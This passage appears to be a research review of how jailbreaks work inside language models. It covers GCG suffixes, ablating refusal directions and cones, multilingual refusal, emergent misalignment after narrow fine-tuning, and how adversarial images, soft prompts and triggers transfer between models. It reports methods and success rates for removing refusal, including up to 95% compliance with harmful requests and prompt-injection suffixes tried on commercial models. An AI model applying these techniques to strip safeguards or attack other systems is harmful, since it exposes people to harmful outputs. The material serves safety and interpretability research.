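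Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found signs of the second case in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using several kinds of attack, including GCG. About 20 heads in each model, mostly in the earliest layers, normally add to the refusal direction but stop doing so under attack. In these heads, the attack text contributed about 1.5 standard deviations less than harmless prompts do, so the attacks do more than dilute the request with neutral text. When the researchers pushed eight of these heads against the refusal direction, Llama 3 complied with 95% of harmful requests and Llama 2 with 82%. When they pushed about 20 random heads the same way, the rates were only 4% and 10%.

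Yin and colleagues also found heads in the middle layers that responded more strongly to the attacks than to plain harmful requests. Evidently, part of the model's response to harmful content persists during a successful attack, so the suffix does not simply displace the request everywhere.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured each suffix's contribution along one fixed direction, the average difference between successful and failed attacks. This contribution was related to universality in much the same way as the dominance score. But they did not compare this direction with the refusal direction, and they list the relation between hijacking and such directions as an open question. A direct test would be to block attention from the suffix and see whether the push disappears, then restore the refusal direction with attention unblocked and see whether refusal returns.

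Other studies suggest that attacks often weaken refusal through attention, but not only in that way. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) found that GCG reduced attention to the harmful request in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the median head's attention to the request fell from about 80% of its original level at the start of the optimisation to about 30% at the end. The same decline occurred with two other kinds of attack. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, however, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) found that the components of Llama 2 7B most important for a suffix's success attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix together. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examined a related attack that supplies the start of the model's answer, and reported that cutting early attention to the supplied text raised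 the refusal rate only from 3% to 24%.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that one explanation can cover all jailbreaks. For each case, they searched for the fewest internal changes that would restore refusal, and needed about six on average in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In one case, two changes were enough: strengthening a feature associated with harmful requests and weakening one associated with harmless questions about code. Their examples came from many kinds of jailbreak, so GCG suffixes could still be more uniform.

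### Small models and unexplained variation

For these suffixes, the evidence for the attention route is stronger than the evidence for the refusal direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened on the route, while the regressions show only that suffixes with a larger push succeed more often. Some of that association is expected, because Ball and colleagues measured the push in the layer where changing the refusal direction affects refusal most. A suffix that makes the model comply would probably lower the activation there, however it worked.

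They also used another model to reword the requests. Versions that activated the refusal direction more strongly were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. Both correlations have the predicted sign, but the changes in activation accounted for less than 4% of the variation in success, and rewording a request can change much else about it.

The three quantities and their interactions explained 69% of the variation in success for Qwen, 59% for Llama 2, 50% for Vicuna and 19% for Llama 3.2. When the regression also allowed each request and each suffix its own base rate of success, these figures rose to 84%, 83%, 87% and 66%. So in Llama 3.2, unidentified differences between particular requests and suffixes explained more than twice as much of the variation as the refusal direction and the sideways shift together. A single direction may describe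 refusal well in some models and still leave out most of what determines whether a given suffix works.

Both studies used only GCG suffixes and open models with at most 13 billion parameters. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG succeeded less often on larger models, the largest of which had 20 billion parameters. Factors other than size also matter, since *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GCG was ineffective on both models it examined, one Gemma and one Llama.

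Transfer to commercial models also appears limited. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used suffixes not to weaken refusal but to make models follow instructions planted in material they were processing. Suffixes made on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters succeeded in roughly 25% to 36% of attempts on other Qwen models, but in under 2% on two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate was higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7% for suffixes made to work across several tasks.

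## Whether refusal runs along one internal direction

A fixed vector added to a model's activations on every request is also a universal perturbation, but it acts inside the model instead of on the input. It tests the low-dimension claim more directly than a change to the input can, because researchers choose the direction themselves and can remove it from the activations as well as add it. A pixel pattern or a suffix passes through many layers, and researchers can only measure afterwards which directions it moved the activations in. Since 2024, several groups have run such tests on chat models' refusal of harmful requests.

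### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. This gave a different vector at each layer and token position, so they tested all the vectors on further instructions and chose as the refusal direction the one that controlled refusal best with little effect on other behaviour. The researchers describe their work as an existence proof, since a search like this can show that a direction with these effects exists, but not that it is the only one.

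The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they refused far fewer when the researchers removed the direction. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless requests too. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. The added vector was only as long as the distance between the two averages, so the effect did not require an unusually large vector.

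Removing the direction worked less evenly on a second set of 159 harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate with and without each model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation.

| Model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
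| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With Llama 2's system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the models mostly kept refusing even after the direction was removed. Further tests suggested that the prompt's wording did not fully explain this. Evidently, something besides that direction can sustain refusal in these models.

Removing the direction did little harm to other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers topics close to those that models refuse, such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes. They also say they do not know what the direction represents, and that it could be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

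### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They trained a vector to pass both the adding and removing tests while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. Removing the difference of averages from Gemma 2 9B cut its TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, but removing the trained vector cut it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the trained vector. Part of the side effect in the earlier work therefore came from how researchers found the direction rather than from refusal itself.

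They then searched for sets of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of all the combinations of several perpendicular vectors with no negative weights. If one vector points right and the other points up, the cone contains those two directions and every direction between them. The researchers ruled out negative weights because these would work against refusal.

To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and removed each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the least effective directions did worse as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate stopped improving at four dimensions.

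The directions in a cone also seem to complement one another. For each request to Gemma 2 2B, the researchers tried several directions from the four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective. They compared this with using a single direction and keeping the best of the same number of randomly varied answers. Using several directions worked better with few attempts, but with many attempts the random variation mattered more.

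### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

Directions that are perpendicular in one layer can still belong to the same mechanism. Removing one leaves that layer's activations along the other unchanged, but later layers compute new activations from what remains and can mix the two. Suppose r and v are perpendicular, and a later layer's activation along r is the sum of the earlier activations along r and v. Removing v from the earlier layer then changes the later activation along r.

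Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference of averages and tracked both on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged in every layer. Several directions met this criterion almost exactly and still controlled refusal much better than random vectors, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together raised the attack success rate, and removing four raised it more than removing the difference of averages did. An optimised suffix could suppress one of these directions, so ordinary input can affect them. The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms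 produce refusal.

### Many sufficient directions, one decision

Cones and independent directions can exist even when the decision depends on a single direction. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses whenever the sum of two activations exceeds 1.5. Harmful requests set both activations to 1, and harmless requests leave both at 0. Removing either activation from a harmful request lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so the model complies. Removing a direction that combines the two with positive weights lowers the sum to between 0 and 1, so removing any direction between the two axes also makes it comply. Adding enough of any of these directions makes the model refuse a harmless request.

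The two activations therefore span a two-dimensional refusal cone. Removing one leaves the other at 1, so in a layer with thousands of other activations they would also come very close to meeting the independence criterion. But the model uses only their sum, which is one direction in activation space, so removing the perpendicular direction, (1, −1), changes nothing.

Wollschläger and colleagues required each direction to pass both the adding test and the removal test. Their results therefore fit a circuit that sums the activations, as in the example, better than one that needs both or one in which either is enough. A circuit that needs both would fail the adding test, and one in which either is enough would fail the removal test. A real model could combine the activations in more complicated ways. Researchers could check by removing one direction and strengthening another to compensate.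 If refusal returned on the same requests as before, the two directions would probably contribute to the same decision.

Neither activation in the example is the single refusal feature, although each passes the tests that led researchers to speak of a refusal direction. The difference of averages also passes these tests, but passing them does not establish what the model represents along that direction.

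### Refusing for safety and refusing on instruction

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed steering dimensionality, the number of directions beyond which adding and removing more of them hardly improves control. By this measure, the example would have a dimension of one. Only coherent answers count as successes, so if 120 of 150 answers are refusals after researchers add a direction, but 15 of those refusals are gibberish, the score is 105/150, or 70%.

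One study examined two kinds of refusal in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For refusal triggered by safety training, the researchers compared activations on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. For refusal in general contexts, they used 200 pairs of answers to harmless questions, in which one answer refused and the other helped. They used three standard methods to extract one, two, three or five directions from each set of comparisons.

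They tested adding on 50 harmless requests. They tested removal on four groups of 50:

- harmful requests alone
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

A single direction controlled safety refusal nearly as well as several directions could. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, even when an instruction told them to refuse. All three extraction methods produced a working direction in Qwen, and two did in Llama. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that several distinct directions can give comparable control, in agreement with Wollschläger and colleagues.

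The method that failed on Llama was principal component analysis, which subtracts the average difference before it looks for directions. If the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the method returns the second axis and misses the first, along which the harmful and harmless requests consistently differ. The method's success on Qwen is more surprising than its failure on Llama.

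Refusal in general contexts was much harder to control. In Llama, adding more than three directions brought little further improvement with one of the methods, and removing even five failed in all four groups. In Qwen, removing directions changed how often the model refused but also made many answers incoherent. The directions for safety refusal did little to stop the models from refusing when they were told to refuse everything.

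These results do not establish that general refusal has more than five dimensions, because a search that misses the right direction can fail however many directions it uses. Wang and colleagues took the general directions from activations at the end of a finished answer, so these directions may reflect that the preceding text is a refusal rather than the decision to refuse, which comes earlier. The models in these tests were also following an instruction, so suppressing refusal might require interfering with instruction-following in general. That would help explain why Qwen became incoherent.

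### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse without being told to and when safety is not a concern, such as when a question lacks essential information. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal in versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusals of hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were almost perpendicular.

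Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. The direction derived from questions that treat the model as a person led to responses stressing that it was not human, while the one from incomplete questions led to brief expressions of confusion.

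The similar rates are less informative than they look, because any sufficiently strong push towards refusal will bring the refusal rate close to 100%. The direction from incomplete questions was an exception: with it, Qwen still refused about half of the requests, the same as without intervention.

The directions differed more clearly in the removal test. Removing a direction based on one kind of refusal made Gemma answer at most 14% of a mixed set of requests it had refused. Removing a single direction calculated from examples of all 11 kinds made it answer 81%, and the corresponding figures were 70% for Llama and 87% for Qwen. One direction can therefore control refusals with many different causes, if the examples used to find it cover those causes.

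Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features active in many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to one topic or style. The direction for each kind of refusal would then be a different mixture of shared and specific features. This may explain how the representation can have many dimensions while the shared part is enough to make the model refuse.

### Reasoning models that need more than one

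*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, July 2026) identified models in which no single direction was enough to suppress refusal. Winninger tested four sizes of Qwen 3, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and the older Qwen 2.5 7B. He trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests and took the directions in activation space along which its output changed fastest. The table gives the attack success rate for the unmodified models, after removing the difference of averages, and after removing one, three or five of the classifier's directions.

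| Model | Unmodified | Difference of averages | One direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the two largest models, so general disruption does not explain the effect of removing the extra directions. But the extra directions failed the adding test. In Qwen 3 8B, adding the first direction produced refusals, but adding the second soon produced gibberish. The third and fourth did almost nothing, and the fifth never caused a refusal. Removing directions suggests that refusal has at least three dimensions in this model, while adding them suggests one. Wang and colleagues require both kinds of control,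 so their definition does not give a clear number of dimensions here.

The simple sum cannot explain this result. In the two-activation example, the difference of averages points exactly along the sum, so removing that direction would always stop the refusal. Refusal in Qwen 3 8B may depend on more than one direction, the methods may all have missed the right one, or later layers may restore part of the signal.

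Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions, but size alone cannot be the reason. Arditi and colleagues reached 78% on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with one direction. Newer safety training or the written reasoning could matter more. The measurements are also uncertain. The two language models that graded the answers agreed only 84% of the time, and Winninger could not explain why removal lowered the general-knowledge score of Qwen 3 14B.

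### Refusal in other languages

If a direction represents refusal itself, it should work in any language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested directions taken from English, German, Chinese and Thai. Ivanova (2026), summarizing that study in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, writes that removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction made models comply with roughly 90% or more of harmful requests in the other languages too.

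Ivanova repeated the experiments on Qwen 2.5 14B with languages that have less training text. Before any intervention, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%, and removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%. Removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English only to 6%.

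A direction computed from a language in which the model rarely refuses may have little to do with refusal. The direction is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests, and if the model answers both, that difference mostly reflects their content. Ivanova says the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusal in any of the languages. This seems too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%.

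Adding the English direction also had a limited effect. It nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian, but the model still complied with 41% of them in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) asked how many refusal directions the languages share. They examined Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B in 18 languages, fitted up to five perpendicular refusal directions to each model, and measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lay along each one. Along Qwen's first direction, the gap was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. The gaps along the remaining directions were near zero or negative outside English. The researchers conclude that refusal across languages is "effectively one-dimensional".

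The choice of measure may favour that answer. If the gap is the distance between two averages, it lies entirely along the line joining them and is zero in any perpendicular direction. It is still informative that one direction separates requests in many languages, because different languages could have had different lines. But in this analysis Ifebi and colleagues examined recorded activations and did not test whether removing the other directions changes refusal.

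Even the first direction hardly separated harmful from harmless requests in the five languages with the least training text, which included Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní. Ifebi and colleagues infer that the models fail to recognise the harm, so the refusal direction receives too little input. A refusal direction shared across languages may therefore not protect speakers of all of them.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

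Emergent misalignment, unlike refusal, is a behaviour that developers did not intend. When researchers fine-tune a chat model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, it can start to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a direction in activation space that produces this behaviour when added to the original chat model. Removing it from the fine-tuned model largely restores normal behaviour. Removing the direction found in one fine-tuned version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also reduced misbehaviour in versions trained on other data.

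According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing the direction at every layer cut the rate of misaligned answers in one such model from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it only from the change made by fine-tuning lowered the rate only to 13%. Fine-tuning apparently does not have to change the model along this direction, since later layers can turn another change into the same signal. Soligo and colleagues similarly found that a very small fine-tuning change worked through a direction that had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the main one but had similar effects later in the network. As with refusal, nearly perpendicular directions can lead to the same behaviour.

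Other comparisons found shared structure too. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that different harmful datasets changed the models' weights in similar directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads in three fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and three of the top five locations were the same in every version. Part of the similarity may arise because the versions being compared start from the same model.

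The format of the training data also mattered. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from versions of Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The direction from insecure code had a similarity of −0.04 with the medical direction and 0.18 with the financial one. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as computer code reduced the similarity with the original medical direction to 0.46.

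Li and colleagues then tried to repair the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A direction that works across several similar datasets can fail or do harm on a different one, much as refusal directions from one setting can fail in another.

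Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour often misbehaved in very different ways. A direction that lowers the overall rate could therefore leave some kinds of misbehaviour almost unchanged.

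## Whether different models share the same directions

A direction that controls misbehaviour in one fine-tuned model often works in another, but those models usually started from the same weights, so separately trained models are a harder test of the shared-feature claim. Image perturbations transfer between separately trained classifiers, though less well than they transfer from one photograph to another, and some text suffixes transfer between chat models. In 2024, however, two groups reported that adversarial images almost never transferred between vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Attempts to explain this exception have clarified what it would mean for two models to share a direction.

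### Images that work on only one model

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 vision-language models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. For each of the 30 models they attacked individually, they found a single image that made the model comply with many different harmful requests. None of these images worked on any other model, even when the two models shared a language model or an image encoder, the part that turns a picture into vectors.

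An image computed for eight models together worked on all eight and on none outside the group. Finding it took about as many steps as finding an image for one model. If the image had exploited a weakness common to all eight, it would probably have worked on a ninth as well. The researchers suspect that there are so many possible images that one can work on all eight models without exploiting a common weakness. Their images had 786,432 colour values with 256 possible levels each, which allows about 10^2,000,000 images, while a suffix of 20 tokens allows only about 10^100 combinations.

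The attack transferred only between models that were nearly copies of each other. In one test, four models started from the same weights, and three of them were trained on all of the fourth's data plus some more. An image computed for the fourth raised the other three's scores for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the fourth. Further training of the same model also removed most of the effect. With the same image, a model scored about 87.5% after one pass through its training data but only about 40% after three passes, close to the 30% it scored without an attack.

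In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a model that converts both pictures and text into tokens. Their best images raised the attack success rate on new requests from 2.5% to 72.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version, but the rate stayed at 0% in the 30-billion-parameter version. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a different design, images raised the rate only from 8.8% to 10.0%, while a text suffix computed for the smaller Chameleon raised it to 41.3%. Text suffixes were not reliable either. One computed from a larger set of requests reached only 7.5% on LLaVA-1.6, and none exceeded 6.3% on the larger Chameleon.

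### One function in two sets of coordinates

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that transfer depends on where a perturbation enters the model. All models receive the same inputs, so a change to the input can affect them in the same way. But each model has its own activation space, so a change to one model's activations may not have the same effect in another.

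They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network turns an input x into H activations, φ(x), and computes the output w·φ(x), where w is a fixed vector of weights. A second network has the activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its output is

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x),

because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, including perturbed ones, so any change to the input has exactly the same effect on both.

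Now suppose we add the same vector δ to both networks' activations instead. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by (Qᵀw)·δ, which equals w·(Qδ). The effects are equal only if w·(Qδ) = w·δ, which an arbitrary Q will not usually satisfy.

For example, suppose one network has the weights (3, 0) and produces the activations (2, 1) for some input, so its output is 6. Rotating both vectors 90 degrees clockwise gives a second network with the weights (0, −3) and the activations (1, −2), and its output is also 6. Adding (−2, 0) to the first network's activations gives (0, 1) and an output of 0. Adding the same vector to the second network's activations gives (−1, −2), and the output is still 6. To get the same effect in the second network, we would have to rotate the added vector too and add (0, 2).

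To estimate how much of an effect would carry over to a second network by chance, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The vector of a given length that most changes the first network's output is parallel to w. The fraction of its effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Because Qw points in a random direction, the effect on the second network is as likely to have the opposite sign as the same sign. Ignoring the sign, its expected size is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of dimensions. For H = 4,096, the size of a layer in many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 1.2%.

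By the paper's formula, the size of the effect falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, although a heading in the paper describes the fall as exponential. Going from 1,024 dimensions to 4,096 halves the effect, from 2.5% to 1.2%. The chance of strong transfer does fall exponentially. The paper's upper bound on the probability that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is about 1.2% with 1,024 dimensions and less than three in a billion with 4,096.

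The proof weakens one argument for shared directions. Networks with completely different activations can respond identically to a perturbation, as the rotated bottleneck networks of Stevinson and colleagues also did, so transfer does not show that two models have similar activations. It is evidence that they compute similar functions near the perturbed inputs. Real classifiers never compute identical functions, and they can agree on nearly all ordinary photographs but disagree on perturbed ones. This would explain why the ImageNet perturbations of 2016 lost part of their effect on other networks.

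### Tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points. They computed universal perturbations that made a network classify images of one class as another chosen class. Some perturbations changed the pixels and others changed the activations at one layer. Both kinds worked on the networks they were computed for. On other networks, the pixel perturbations succeeded about as often or slightly less often, while the activation perturbations succeeded much less often. Perturbations to the first layer's activations occasionally transferred, possibly because the networks do not differ much at that layer.

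The pixel perturbations may have been unusually strong. The researchers limited the change to each pixel value, with limits ranging from 0.25 to 1.0. If the colour values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit is about eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10. A perturbation that large can contain a visible pattern of the target class, and any good classifier might respond to that pattern.

For language models, the researchers compared text suffixes with soft prompts, which are vectors fed to the model as if they were the embeddings of extra tokens. Each model looks up its own vector for a word, whereas a soft prompt gives every model the same numbers. The researchers computed soft prompts of 80 vectors for eight models, grouped so that models in the same group had layers of the same size. Hardly any soft prompt increased harmful answers in another model. This result is less firm than the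 one for CIFAR-10, because the soft prompts' success on the models they were computed for varied a good deal from run to run.

They then tested whether soft prompts would transfer between models with well-aligned activations. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, many with the same success rate as on the original. Given the same text, any two of the 13 had activations with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

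This experiment also bears on the suggestion that images fail to transfer because they have too much freedom. In a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, a soft prompt consists of 327,680 numbers, so the same problem could affect it. But the soft prompts for the fine-tuned Llama models had similar freedom and transferred well. Freedom may make it easier to find a solution that fits only one model, but it does not prevent transfer when the models' activations are aligned.

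Gupta and colleagues also tested text suffixes on the collection of vision-language models on which images had failed. They computed each suffix for two models and tested it on 14 others, without any image. The success rates for a single suffix ranged from 0% to 100%, and there was some sign that suffixes transferred better to models built on the same language model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that turning a language model into a vision-language model can undo its safety training, so these models may be easy targets. But images had failed on models from the same collection, so weak safety training does not explain the difference between text and images.

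### How a picture reaches the language model

The proof does not directly explain why the images failed, because an image is an input too. If two vision-language models computed the same function of pixels and words, an image that worked on one would work on the other. Gupta and colleagues address this by treating text as the real input and an image as closer to a change in the language model's activations. In most of these models, an image encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into vectors the language model can use. Two projectors can learn different conversions, so the same image may reach two language models as unrelated vectors.

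The researchers compared the models' activations on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. Immediately after the projector, no two models had similar activations, but by the final layer, models built on the same language model had similar activations again. Perturbations did transfer when the researchers applied them directly to the projector's output vectors. An earlier result from Schaeffer and colleagues also suggests that the projector hinders transfer. They found that adversarial images did not transfer between two models with identical starting weights if one model's projector had been trained alone before the rest of the model.

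Chameleon has no projector of this kind, yet images computed for it did not transfer either. Gupta and colleagues did not test models without one, and suggest only that these also represent images in dissimilar ways. They identify where transfer probably fails in one common design, but their account does not yet predict which kinds of input will transfer.

### One perturbation for many image encoders

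Some image perturbations transfer to vision-language models. Huang and colleagues designed X-Transfer to find a single pattern that changes the vectors many CLIP encoders produce for most pictures. They tested the perturbations on nine CLIP encoders that they had not used to compute them, and on several vision-language models. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 12 out of 255, compared with a limit of 10 in the 2016 study.

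Success here means the relative drop in a model's score, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table's first two result columns are averages over the nine encoders, and the last two are for captions that BLIP2 and LLaVA-7B wrote for a standard set of photographs.

| Encoders used to compute the perturbation | Eight classification datasets | ImageNet alone | BLIP2 captions | LLaVA-7B captions |
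|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 18.9% | 9.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 44.8% | 21.0% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 52.9% | 24.2% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 29.6% |

The rise from 48.4% to 69.2% is good evidence that CLIP encoders share some weaknesses. If the perturbation computed on 16 encoders exploited a separate weakness in each, as the images computed for eight vision-language models seem to have done, it would work no better on a new encoder than a perturbation computed on just one. In classification, the gains shrink after the first 16 encoders, to 4.4 percentage points for the next 16 and 2.0 for the 32 after those.

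The patterns give some idea of what the encoders share. Many look like buildings mixed with text-like shapes, and they become clearer as the number of encoders grows. Encoders trained on remote-sensing images, such as satellite photographs, produce patterns that look like those images, so at least part of the content comes from the training data. However, Huang and colleagues found that the encoders do not classify the patterns as people do, and matched some building-like patterns with unrelated concepts such as cheese.

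Transfer also depended on the type of encoder. Perturbations from vision transformers could disrupt convolutional encoders, but those from convolutional encoders did poorly on transformers. This suggests that the two types are not equally sensitive to the same patterns. Transformers may share only some of the convolutional encoders' weaknesses, or they may be harder to fool in general, so that a perturbation strong enough to fool them is more than strong enough to fool convolutional encoders.

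The attacker's goal may explain the contrast with the failed images of 2024. A perturbation that spoils the vectors describing a picture will probably make the caption wrong whatever the projector does with them. An image that overcomes refusal has to produce a particular effect inside the language model, and that effect depends on the projector. Aiming for a specific output does not seem to be what prevents transfer. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a single CLIP model to compute perturbations that make other models recognize a chosen object. These succeeded on up to 85% of ImageNet pictures and in up to 80% of tests on commercial vision-language models, including Claude 3.5. Gupta and colleagues list several differences between the image attacks that transfer and those that don't, and say it is unclear which matters most.

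Adversarial patches also transferred strongly between three driving models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, placed patterned patches in simulated street scenes and measured how often each model recommended unsafe actions. Patches computed for one model kept 73% to 91% of their effect on another. The researchers attribute much of this to similar image encoders. However, OmniDrive, which they describe as partly isolated because its encoder is different, had an average vulnerability of 0.81, nearly the same as the most vulnerable model's 0.82.

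### Text triggers and safety training

Text attacks do not transfer to every model either. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) computed GCG triggers for the same combinations of models as Zou and colleagues (2023). They tested the triggers on 13 open models and measured how much each one increased the share of harmful answers.

The results depended on how developers had trained the models to refuse. They had trained some models only to imitate examples of good answers. They had also trained others, including Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, with preference optimisation, which rewards a model for answers that people or other models prefer. Triggers transferred to several, but not all, of the models trained only by imitation. For Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero.

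Computing triggers on the more resistant models themselves did not help. Triggers computed on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa, although the two models are closely related. This is weak evidence against shared directions, because the triggers barely worked even on the models they were computed on. Those computed on the larger Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

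In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG does not reliably find triggers that transfer to well-defended models, not that no such trigger exists. Ball and colleagues also found uneven transfer, which was stronger towards the more easily attacked of their two models. As with the image encoders, transfer may depend as much on how resistant the target is as on what the two models have in common.

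### Similarity as a predictor

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to separate these influences in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts from each of 20 open models. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. A grading model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and the jailbreak counts as successful if the highest score is at least 0.5.

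To compare two models, the researchers used 10,000 harmless requests. For each request, they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest to its own in each model. The similarity is the number of requests on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 50 requests, they contain 150 different requests in total, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Unrelated lists would share about one request, which gives 0.005. The measure works even if the models have layers of different sizes, and rotating one model's activations does not change it.

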